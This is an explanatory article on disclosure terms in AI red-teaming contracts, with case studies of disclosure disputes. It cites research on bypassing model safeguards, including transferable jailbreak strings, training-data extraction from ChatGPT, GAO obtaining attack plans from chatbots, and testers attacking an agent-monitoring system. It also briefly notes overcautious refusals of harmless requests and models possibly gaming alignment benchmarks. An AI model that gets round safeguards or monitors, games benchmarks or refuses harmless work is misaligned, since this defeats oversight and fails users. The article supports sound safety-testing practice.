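# Rules of engagement for AI red-teaming contracts: dual-use clauses and deciding disclosure before testing begins

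## What are rules of engagement for testing an AI system?

Rules of engagement for testing an AI system are terms, fixed before testing starts, that set out what testers may do, when they stop and what happens to their findings. Testing here means red teaming, which is attacking a system as an adversary or a careless user might, to find flaws before they cause harm. The developer is the company that builds the system and usually grants access to it. The tester is an outside person or organisation. An engagement is one agreed piece of testing with a start and an end.

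Much of what the parties write down is routine, such as dates, contacts and accounts. It is harder to agree on how to disclose a severe finding, which is a result that shows a realistic path to serious harm, because both silence and full publication carry risk. Suppose a tester gets a chatbot to give working help with a biological weapon. If the tester tells only the developer, nobody else can check that the developer has dealt with the problem, but publishing the whole conversation would make the help available to anyone.

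### From military exercises to AI

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces red-teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious settings. By the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for the group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and "blue team" for the group that represented the United States. People in computer security later adopted the term. They also do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, often using real attackers' tools on live systems and data. Some security writers distinguish the two, saying that a red team models an adversary and maps where a system could fail, while a penetration tester actively tries to break in. The difference hardly matters for writing rules, because both kinds of tester need written permission to do things that the owner, and often the law, would normally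 forbid.

AI developers adopted red teaming in the early 2020s. A typical attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Unlike a benchmark, which uses the same fixed questions for every model, a red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing. But finding no flaws is weak evidence that there are none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

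*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes current use of the term as "overly broad". There is also little official guidance specific to AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, published advice to outside evaluators in July 2026. That advice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), expressly excludes red-team testing. People drafting rules for AI therefore tend to go back to a guide from 2008. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites that guide as its source when it lists rules of engagement among the legal safeguards for outside testing.

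### The documents, and the NIST template

Special Publication 800-115, a guide by Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines rules of engagement in its glossary as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties set before a security test. They authorize the team to carry out defined activities without asking for permission again.

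Rules of engagement usually accompany two other documents. A statement of work is the part of the contract that sets out what the tester will deliver, by when and for how much. The security consultancy RMA Security tells clients that it formalises its engagement terms there, which is one way to make the rules binding. NIST notes that a client's lawyers may also require outside testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which bars them from passing sensitive or proprietary information to anyone the client has not approved.

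The NIST template for rules of engagement has seven parts. The first states the test's purpose, boundaries, assumptions and risks. The logistics part names every tester and contact person and gives the hours, place and equipment. The communication part covers meetings and, more importantly, incidents, including when to halt, whom to call and how to resume. The target part lists the systems that testers may attack and has an "exclude list" of those they may not, such as a payroll database that the client cannot risk losing. If part of the target runs on someone else's network, that network's owner must usually consent in writing too. The execution part separates allowed from forbidden activities, down to whether testers may create or modify files, and sets out how they gather, store, send and destroy data. The last two parts cover reporting and signatures.

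NIST's template is thorough, and an AI tester could use most of it with small changes, but it includes almost nothing about publication. The reporting section covers what the client receives and how often. The template has no provision for a tester who wants to tell the public, and no date after which they may. Elsewhere in the guide, NIST leans towards secrecy. It warns that an attacker could use test results as a blueprint, and notes that some clients end outside testers' access to the data after the final report. If the rules don't cover publication and the tester is bound by a non-disclosure agreement, the agreement keeps them from speaking publicly.

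That default is reasonable for a company's internal network, because the client owns the system, can repair it and bears much of the damage if it fails. It is less reasonable for an AI model with millions of users, because people outside the contract bear much of the risk.

The AI Research Center's *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* lists what rules of engagement should add for AI systems. The technical items include the exact model version, the system instructions, the filters, the connected tools, the memory and the sampling settings. The list also covers questions of power, such as who selected the testers, who pays them and who controls publication. It is a proposal with no official standing. Developers' guidance has so far concentrated on the technical items. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state the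 claim under test, the system, the budget, the methods and the checks on validity, subject to security or confidentiality concerns. It does not address who decides whether a report is published, which developers and outside evaluators were openly disputing in 2026.

### Kinds of engagement

Who invites the tester, how much the tester can see and who pays all affect what the rules have to cover.

| Kind | Who starts it | Usual access | Who usually pays |
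|---|---|---|---|
| Hired contractor | Developer | Whatever the contract grants | Developer |
| Evaluator with pre-release access | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | An unreleased model, mostly through prompts | Varies |
| Government institute | Institute and developer, by agreement | Released or unreleased models, sometimes details of safeguards | The public |
| Embedded evaluator | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Internal systems, from inside the company | Varies |
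| Bug bounty (a standing offer of rewards for flaws) | Developer, by open call | The public product or a special test version | Developer, per accepted flaw |
| Uninvited researcher | Researcher | The public product | Researcher or their funder |

In practice, one assessment can combine several kinds of testing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another research group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on models that companies had shared, information from those companies and an embedded exercise. A single confidentiality clause would suit such an arrangement poorly, because testers learn different things inside a company than they do by prompting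 its model.

Government institutes have a public role that contractors lack, though they too depend on cooperation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that testing partnerships with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led to concrete improvements in its systems. In its *Call for participants*, published in June 2026, the EU AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications to require of external evaluators.

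Researchers who test a system uninvited have no negotiated terms and work under the same terms of service as any other customer. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or suspend researchers who report flaws. It favours a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

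Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself into three depths. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. They may also get a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, which shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets testers see all of the model's internal calculations. The paper combines these depths with increasing amounts of background information to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

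Testers with deeper access find dangers they would miss by prompting alone. They also hold more information that could leak, so a developer who grants this access has better grounds for asking for confidentiality. The risk is that a clause written to protect trade secrets also covers the safety findings.

Outside evaluators also have little time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

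### How an AI finding differs from a software bug

Security testers mostly look for vulnerabilities, which are reproducible, exploitable weaknesses that can feasibly be given a specific fix. AI products have these too, for instance in the tools that connect a model to other software. But many of an AI red team's findings are behavioural flaws, which are harmful or unreliable patterns in what a model does, and these often have no specific fix. Rules copied from software testing handle such flaws poorly, for four reasons.

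*A harmful answer appears with some probability.* The same prompt can draw a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. If the harmful answer comes once in 200 attempts on average, a tester who tries 100 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing it, while a service that receives the prompt a million times will give it about 5,000 times. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts this randomness among the unavoidable limits on replicating a test. Results also depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) the model is allowed to use. OpenAI cites cyberattack exercises in which UK AISI raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A developer and a tester can therefore disagree in good faith about whether a finding is real, unless they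 agree beforehand how many attempts count and at what budget.

*A flaw in an AI system may have no definite fix.* At a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury argued that the mechanisms behind AI harms are hard to identify, which makes mitigation hard. Retraining the model or adding a filter may only make the behaviour rarer, and can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Feffer and colleagues point to models so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. With software, the person who finds a flaw normally keeps it quiet until the repair is ready. If there is no definite repair, there is no obvious point at which to disclose the flaw.

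*An attack may carry over to other developers' models.* In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues computed strings of text that broke the safeguards of openly available models, and some of the same strings also worked on commercial chatbots from several companies. Software has a similar problem when many products share a code library, but engineers can look up who uses the library, whereas somebody has to try the attack on each model. OpenAI uses "universal jailbreak" for a single attack pattern that works across many prompts or tasks, which doesn't necessarily mean it works on another developer's model. Even if an attack does carry over, a contract between one tester and one developer may forbid the tester to warn the others.

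*The output itself may be dangerous.* Working instructions for a weapon remain just as useful after the developer has repaired the model that wrote them, whereas an exploit for a software bug loses much of its value once users install the patch. A dual-use finding is one that helps defenders but would also help someone cause harm, and the record of the test can be the most hazardous part of it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* takes maximum transparency as the default for evaluators but, according to UK AISI's summary of the Canadian position, allows for "selective disclosure", which means withholding details such as chemical and biological test data or jailbreak methods. The withholding terms should specify which details to hold back.

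### What early AI red teams disclosed

The survey by Feffer and colleagues is the best record of the period when developers were inventing these practices. They examined six exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and a range of models at the hacker convention DEF CON, and reviewed 104 research papers. The six exercises came from public reports, so they do not represent everything companies did in private.

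The exercises had little in common except the name. Some teams looked for a specific danger, such as risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Crowdworkers and convention visitors spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to hold back the model. Feffer and colleagues suspected that internal teams would probably never recommend blocking a release. Outside teams might recommend it, but they often had no power to stop the release.

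Disclosure varied just as much, because there was no standard for it. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour. One included a full dataset of 38,961 attacks, released to help people test other models. In other cases the details were kept private as "too sensitive", especially where the work involved national security or the model was already in public use. Anthropic was piloting a process for sharing vulnerabilities with appropriate outsiders, but it was still unfinished. Developers also tended not to explain how they fixed problems, so readers often could not tell whether the fixes had worked.

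Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every AI risk "verges on security theater", and wrote a set of questions for future exercises. Several concern disclosure: who will have access to the reports, when and why, and what justifies withholding or delaying them. They put these questions in the last of three phases, after the testing.

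## What happens when a severe finding arrives and nothing was agreed?

Parties who leave disclosure until after testing have to negotiate it when each side knows what is at stake. The company knows which product the finding threatens, and the tester has an important result and often a journal or conference date coming up. Medicine and computer security have the best-documented disputes of this kind, and AI has a few recent ones. Some began without any agreement, while others involved a contract that made things worse.

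### A sponsor's veto over a drug study

In 1987 Flint Laboratories approached Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, about comparing its thyroid drug Synthroid with three competing versions. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by Flint's claim that competing drugs were not equivalent. Both sides expected the study to support that claim. The contract Dong signed in May 1988 said the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint, according to Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA. This clause gave Flint a veto over publication, but Dong thought it was routine. Such clauses were common, partly because the university did not generally require central review of these contracts until 1993.

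By the end of 1990 Dong's team had found that all four versions were equivalent. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It alleged scores of deficiencies, including failures to do things the study plan had never called for, and complained to the university's chancellor and several department heads. Two university investigations found only minor problems. Dong's team made numerous changes to accommodate Boots and sent the paper to JAMA in April 1994. JAMA accepted it and scheduled it for 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it twelve days beforehand. One university lawyer had told her the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new one advised withdrawal and said the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued.

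Boots was selling its drug business, which BASF bought in March 1995 for $1.4 billion and merged into its subsidiary Knoll. That July, company employees published the team's data, without crediting the team, in a reanalysis that reached the opposite conclusion. Carter Eckert, the company's president, claimed to have "stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". Knoll stopped blocking the original paper only in November 1996, after the Wall Street Journal had reported the story and the US Food and Drug Administration had found that Knoll had misbranded Synthroid. JAMA published the paper in April 1997.

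Dong's team calculated that switching patients to the other versions might save $356 million a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997) put the possible cost of the delay to consumers at more than $2 billion. That is roughly the annual saving multiplied by the years lost, so the figure seems to assume that everyone would have switched at once. Synthroid users later brought a class action. According to The Nation, Knoll offered to settle it for close to $100 million, or about two months' sales in a market of that size.

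The university's policy already allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment on a manuscript, and 60 more if there was a patent to file. With those terms in the contract, Boots could have made all its objections and Dong could still have published in 1991. Once Dong had signed a contract containing the veto, the remaining option was to ask a judge whether the veto was reasonable. The university suggested this to the researchers, but they feared a long court case that they might have to fight alone.

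### Patient risks and a clause that may not have applied

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug meant to remove the excess iron that builds up in patients who need regular transfusions. *The Olivieri Report* (2001) gives the findings of an inquiry set up by the Canadian Association of University Teachers into her dispute with the sponsor, the drug company Apotex. The 1993 contract, for one trial, let Apotex control communication of the data until a year after the trial ended, which university policy then allowed. The 1995 contract, for a second trial, had no confidentiality clause. The inquiry found that both contracts let Apotex end the trial at any time.

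In early 1996 Olivieri saw signs that the drug was losing its effect, which would leave patients exposed to organ damage. The hospital's research ethics board told her to inform patients and regulators, and she did. Apotex ended the trials and threatened to sue. When she identified a second risk, progressive liver damage, Apotex sent more legal warnings, according to Schafer (2020).

It is doubtful that the contract supported those threats. Schafer describes the 1993 contract as prohibiting disclosure "to any third party" without the company's permission, but CAUT says the risks came to light in research that no confidentiality clause covered. The threats still had an effect. Olivieri presented her results at a scientific meeting, but her lawyer advised her not to talk when Rennie wanted to interview her for the JAMA editorial.

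The inquiry published its report on 26 October 2001. According to CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, it exonerated Olivieri and blamed Apotex for trying to prevent disclosure of the risks, and the hospital and university for failing to support her. The inquiry's sponsor, an association of university teachers, was not neutral, though the committee's members worked unpaid and insisted on measures to keep them independent. An earlier review, led by the former medical dean Arnold Naimark, had blamed Olivieri and alleged that she had not adequately protected her patients.

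Both contracts needed an exception for risks to people. CAUT's *Report Vindicates Dr. Nancy Olivieri* asked universities and hospitals to ban any agreement that in any way stops researchers from disclosing risks to the public. An exception would not have kept the trials going, but it would have removed the argument over which contract covered which data. It would also have had to survive termination, because otherwise a sponsor could escape it by ending the trial.

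### How often sponsors held such rights

Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues measured this in a 2006 JAMA study of protocols, the documents that set out a trial's plan. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* reports that 91% of the 44 industry-sponsored protocols they studied, approved in 1994 and 1995, constrained publication, and that none of the resulting articles mentioned the constraints. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* found similar constraints in 41 of 44 trials (93%) approved in Denmark in 2004, and none of the trials had told participants about them.

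*Agreements between Industry and Academia* examined a larger sample, 456 protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada. In 393 of them (86%), the sponsor could disapprove a publication or at least review it. A sponsor with only a right of review can comment on a publication but cannot block it, so the 86% figure does not show how many sponsors had a veto like the one in Dong's contract.

Universities could refuse such terms, and many said they did. In a 2004 survey of 107 American medical schools, about 85% said they would not approve a contract that let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether results were published, while the other 15% would have allowed it.

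### Two fights over conference talks

Security researchers often present flaws at conferences, so a dispute over disclosure can have a fixed deadline. In January 2005 the security company ISS asked its employee Michael Lynn to reverse-engineer the software in Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Lynn found that an attacker could take control of a router, which Cisco had said was impossible. ISS itself proposed a talk on the work to the Black Hat conference. In an interview, Zetter's *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb* (2005), Lynn says that Cisco staff came for a demonstration on 14 June and probably saw his slides that day.

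By Lynn's account, Cisco became alarmed only when the talk appeared on the conference website. It wanted the talk delayed for a year, by which time the next version of its router software would be out. Three weeks of negotiation failed, according to The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute* (2005). On Monday 25 July, ISS withdrew the talk, and the organisers let Cisco employees tear the presentation out of the printed proceedings. On Wednesday, Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway.

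Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and the Black Hat conference for copyright infringement, misuse of trade secrets and breach of contract, as eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* reported. ISS argued that it owned the research because Lynn had done it as an employee, according to CRN's *Cisco, ISS File For Injunction In Black Hat Vulnerability Flap*. Cisco argued that its software licence forbade reverse engineering. By Thursday afternoon, Lynn had agreed to hand over his material and stop spreading it.

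The employment contract and the software licence set written terms, but neither had been written with a severe finding in mind. Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) objected to the manner of disclosure. It said that Cisco and ISS had prepared another talk, which covered the flaw without the code that would help an attacker, and that they were told they could not give it. Despite the lawsuit, everyone apparently accepted that the public could hear of the flaw that week, and they disagreed about how much detail to give. If they had agreed in June on what the slides could show and on a deadline for Cisco to object, they would have had little left to fight about in July. Lynn would still have found a year's delay hard to accept. He thought router owners were neglecting to install fixes because nobody had told them how serious the danger was.

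Even the handling of the attack code was improvised. Lynn says ISS wanted to give the working version to its sales engineers and penetration testers. He says he resigned over this about a month before the conference, but stayed when ISS let him decide who could have the code.

The Boston case three years later began without a contract. Three undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had found weaknesses in the fare cards of the city's transit authority, the MBTA. They were due to speak at the DEF CON convention on 10 August 2008 and had advertised the talk with the line "Want free subway rides for life?" According to Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), the MBTA heard about the talk and met the students on 5 August. The students declined to hand over their slides but agreed to write a three-page summary. The MBTA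 sued them and MIT on 8 August, and the next day a judge issued an order that stopped the talk.

A second judge lifted the order on 19 August. The MBTA had relied on a federal law against transmitting code that damages computers, and the judge thought the law probably did not cover a discussion of security weaknesses. By then the MBTA had defeated its own purpose by including the students' slides in its public court filings. The filings contained enough detail to repeat the attack, according to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper. In December the two sides announced that they were working together on the fare system's security.

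On 18 August the MBTA had asked the court for a five-month ban on disclosure so that it could upgrade its equipment. Five months is a plausible time to repair a city's fare system, but the request came eight days after the planned talk. The MBTA could have set the same period in advance in a standing policy, with an address for reports and a promise not to sue anyone who followed it. The students might have ignored such a policy, since their advertisement suggests they wanted a large audience. But they would have had a rule to follow, and the MBTA would have had a stronger complaint if they broke it.

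### An AI disclosure that worked

In July 2023, researchers noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely, and by the end of the month had established that it was reproducing text from its training data, including real people's contact details. They had no engagement or contract with OpenAI. Seven of the ten researchers were affiliated with Google DeepMind, a competitor, which might have made the situation awkward.

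In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe borrowing a rule from software security instead of negotiating one. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish, and this private period is called an embargo. The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, discussed the details with the company, and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also sent drafts to the makers of the other models in the study. When a reporter tried the published attack, ChatGPT refused the request, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*.

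Several circumstances helped. As far as the researchers could tell, the attack worked on only one model, so one company could deal with it. It was also easy to block. The researchers had confirmed their finding by matching ChatGPT's output to text already on the internet, so publication did not give anyone a new means of doing harm. Above all, both sides could recognise 90 days as a normal period that neither had made up for this case.

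The embargo did not guarantee secrecy. In early August, several other people independently found the same behaviour and discussed it publicly, without realising that the text was training data. If one of them had realised this, the finding would have become public before OpenAI received the draft.

The 90 days also did not produce a full repair. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' account for general readers, says that blocking one attack leaves the underlying flaw in place because the model has still memorised the data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) later used two new attacks to recover thousands of training examples from commercial models. This is an argument for setting a publication date when a behavioural flaw has no definite fix. If publication had depended on a complete repair,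 the finding could have stayed private for years.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes a similar approach to a different flaw. Its authors worked with the companies whose products they had shown to be affected, so that protections were in place before publication. They also sent advance copies to companies that might be affected but whose systems they could not check. They argue that silence would not have kept the flaw from attackers, because another team had found it at about the same time.

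### When the output is a plan for an attack

Training data is a relatively easy case. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They used common techniques to get past the safeguards of all four and obtained feasible plans for violent attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October 2026 and made public on 18 November, names the four products but labels their results only as platforms A to D. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO withheld specific results and model information to prevent misuse, and shared its findings with the companies on request. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests.

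GAO had good reason to hold back the plans. Hiding which product gave which result is more debatable. It avoids pointing attackers to the most useful system, and a ranking would have meant little because GAO ran its experiment only once on each platform. But customers cannot compare the products, and outsiders have little information for checking whether a particular company's improvements worked.

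A standing policy would have suited this test, but a contract agreed beforehand would not, because a developer who knows about a covert test can prepare for it. Developers could publish a contact for government testers, and an agency could commit to notifying each company within days, without waiting for a request, and to repeating the test before publishing.

### Six kinds of failure

The same few things go wrong across these fields, often several in one case.

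| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | A company keeps a finding from people who need it | Boots and Knoll block Dong's paper |
| Deadlock | The parties keep arguing and nothing is settled | Four years of objections to Dong's study |
| Dilution | The public gets a weakened or altered version | The company's reanalysis of Dong's data |
| Rushed publication | Usable details come out before those at risk can prepare | The MBTA's court filings |
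| Retaliation | The finder faces lawsuits, dismissal or attacks on their reputation | Apotex's legal threats to Olivieri |
| No one to report to | The finder knows of nobody with the authority to receive and act on the finding | An AI attack that affects several developers |

Deadlock rarely lasts, because one side has a deadline or loses patience. In Lynn's case, stalled talks were followed within a week by a cancelled presentation, an unauthorised one and a lawsuit. The argument over what to withhold from the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012 also began after the research was finished. A comment period with an end date prevents most of this, because both sides then know what happens if one stays silent or they still disagree.

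Dilution is harder to detect, because readers of a published report have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Rennie cites a survey of American research centres run jointly by universities and companies, in which 35% of the signed agreements let the sponsor delete information from publications, 53% let it delay them, and 30% allowed both. Deletions can be legitimate, as GAO's were, but GAO's readers know about them, unlike readers of a diluted report.

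Retaliation also affects people outside the dispute. Knoll's investigators looked for conflicts of interest among Dong's colleagues, who had none. After the Cisco settlement, Marc Maiffret, a security executive, told The Register that he expected researchers to keep looking for flaws in Cisco's products but stop reporting them to Cisco. AI companies have also suspended testers' accounts, and two testers were arrested in an Iowa courthouse they had been hired to test. A safe harbour is the usual remedy, but Olivieri's experience suggests that a company may threaten to sue even when its legal case is weak, so testers need to know who will pay for their defence.

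The last type leaves the fewest records, since a finding that nobody receives doesn't lead to a lawsuit or a paper. Olivieri had an ethics board that could tell her to speak and regulators who were obliged to listen, but AI testers had no equally clear route. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, described wide uncertainty about what red teams should disclose, how and to whom, and proposed a central body to receive their results. Nasr and colleagues avoided the problem by writing to every developer whose model they had studied. That works when a few known companies are affected, but not when an attack might affect anyone who has built a product on a vulnerable model.

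### Do such engagements tend to fail?

Disputes like these suggest that engagements without agreed terms tend to fail, but they can't establish how often, because they are known only through somebody suing, resigning or going to a newspaper. The public record has little on testers who agreed on a date with the developer and published quietly, and nothing on findings that a company suppressed completely, so the known cases could overstate or understate the failure rate.

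Not all of the failures came from missing terms. Dong's trouble came from a contract that was perfectly clear about publication. Olivieri had one contract with a confidentiality clause and one without, and received threats regardless. Lynn's employer and Cisco both had documents to sue on. Only the MIT students, Nasr and colleagues and GAO started with no publication terms. The students were sued, but the case ended in cooperation. Nasr and colleagues' disclosure went smoothly, and GAO produced a cautious report that leaves some questions open. In this small sample, bad clauses did more damage than missing ones. A tester offered a contract that lets the developer veto publication would do better to have no contract, if the work is possible without one. For models that are not yet public it usually isn't, because the developer controls access.

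The nearest thing to a rate comes from a survey of 2,100 life scientists that JAMA published alongside Dong's paper. Almost 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months, and 28% of those, or about one in twenty of all respondents, said they had done so to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey covered ordinary findings as well as severe ones, and it did not separate delays that sponsors demanded from delays that the scientists chose. A similar survey of AI testers would be cheap to run, though those under the strictest agreements might not be free to answer.

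## Why settle disclosure before testing begins?

Before a test starts, neither the developer nor the tester knows what the test will find, so each can accept a rule it would refuse once it knew the rule worked against it. The developer wants a clean report that outsiders believe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the appeal of outside evaluation. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions.

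Readers have good reason to believe a clean report only if the tester was also free to publish a bad one. A developer who wants to benefit from good results therefore has to give up control over the publication of bad ones. Before testing, the developer may benefit from agreeing to this because the report could still be clean. After a severe finding, publication can only hurt the developer, who then has a strong reason to renegotiate.

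Testers can change their minds too. A tester who wants access to an unreleased model may happily agree to wait 90 days before publishing and to leave out attack instructions. Once the same tester has a striking result, waiting seems to have only drawbacks.

### The sum before and after

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a test produces a severe finding. Publishing that finding would cost the developer 100, in whatever unit one likes, and a credible clean report would be worth 10. If the developer agrees in advance that the tester may publish either result, its expected gain is

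0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5

So the developer should sign. Now suppose testing produces the severe finding and the parties have no agreement on disclosure. Allowing publication would cost the developer 100 and bring it no benefit, so it would rationally spend almost that much on lawyers, delay or attacks on the study to prevent it. The developer has the same interests as before, but it now knows the result.

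It might also offer the tester money or future work to stay silent, and the tester might accept. Both would be better off than if they had fought, but the people at risk from the flaw would not learn about it. So even a late negotiation that ends in agreement can turn out badly for everyone else.

A developer would do better still with a secret veto. It would publish the clean results, suppress the severe ones and expect to gain 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, more than twice the 4.5 it expects from the honest bargain. Readers who know about the veto will trust a clean report less, but the developer still does better with the veto if a clean report keeps more than about 47% of its value (0.95 × 4.74 ≈ 4.5). This is a strong reason to publish the terms along with the results. Readers of the drug trials that Gøtzsche and colleagues examined were not told about such terms.

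### Which developers will sign

The bargain stops benefiting the developer when the expected loss from a severe finding equals the expected benefit of a clean report. The break-even probability of a severe finding is the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the loss. With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 100, it is 10/110, or about 9%. Terms that reduce the loss from publication, such as an embargo long enough to put new safeguards in place, raise this threshold. If an embargo halved the loss to 50, the break-even probability would be 10/60, or about 17%.

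| Chance of a severe finding | Expected gain if publication costs 100 | Expected gain if publication costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 10% | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| 15% | −6.5 | 1.0 |
| 20% | −12.0 | −2.0 |

Developers who expect bad news will therefore decline strict terms, even though their systems most need testing. Those who accept will look safer than the industry as a whole. A refusal is only weak evidence that a developer puts its own chance of a severe finding above 9%, since it may have other reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets.

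One remedy is for customers or regulators to penalise refusal. With a penalty of 20, a developer would sign at any probability up to 30/110, or about 27%. Public pledges might have a little of this effect. Anthropic notes that the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, so a signatory that turned all of them away would have to explain why.

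The weakest assumption in the argument is that neither side knows the result. A developer has usually tested its own model before any outsider does. If it has already found the flaw, the 5% risk no longer applies, and drafting the terms early won't make strict ones attractive. The parties can partly avoid this problem by signing terms that cover several future models, including some the developer hasn't trained yet. A developer could also respond by testing harder in private and repairing what it finds, to bring its risk below the break-even point before outsiders test the model, which would be good if the repairs actually fix the flaws.

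### Contracts that cannot list every finding

Agreeing early is harder when nobody can say what the test might turn up. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some future events uncovered, as nearly all contracts do. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, studied who decides what to do when one of those events occurs. In their theory, it is normally the owner of the assets the parties are using. They used the term "residual rights of control" for the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

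Suppose a supplier builds a machine that can make parts for only one customer. Once the machine exists, the customer can demand a lower price because the supplier has nowhere else to sell the parts. A supplier who foresees this will spend less on the machine or won't build it. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

In an AI engagement, the developer owns the model and controls the accounts and usually the logs. If the rules don't cover a finding, the developer can cut off access before the tester has confirmed it, or withhold the data that would settle an argument. A tester who expects this has less reason to spend weeks on the problems most likely to cause a dispute. Betty Dong's thyroid study is an extreme case of hold-up, because she had done all the work before she learned how the sponsor would use its veto.

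The theory doesn't fit AI testing perfectly, because its basic version has no third party who could be hurt by the deal. In that version, the two parties negotiate an efficient outcome after the surprise, and the damage comes from investing too little beforehand. In AI testing, the deal could hurt the public, which makes it more important not to leave unlisted findings to the developer by default.

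Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. This is a reason to expect many findings that the contract doesn't list. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Lawyers can't write a complete schedule of dangerous results if experts can't agree on what would count as one.

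The contract can instead settle who decides on disclosure, by when and by what standard. For example, the parties might agree that any finding outside the listed classes goes to a reviewer they both named at signing. The reviewer would have ten working days to decide whether a passage would give an attacker substantial help not easily available elsewhere. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the tester could publish everything except that passage.

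Each part of this clause prevents a different argument. Naming the reviewer at signing keeps the parties from fighting over who is neutral once they know which answer they want. The deadline prevents either side from winning by stalling, as Boots did for four years. The test limits the reviewer to the question of harm, so embarrassment to the developer doesn't count. The fallback matters just as much, because the side it favours has no reason to hurry.

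A disclosure rule set before testing can work even when neither side knows what the difficult material will be. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still say so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because it had secured the right to disclose redactions.

Agreeing on terms early may also make disappointment easier to bear. In a 2008 paper, Hart and Moore argued that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to, and that people who get less than that work grudgingly. A developer that agreed to a 90-day wait before publication will probably resent publication on day 91 less than one that never agreed to a date, though nobody seems to have tested this on AI companies.

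### What early terms can cost

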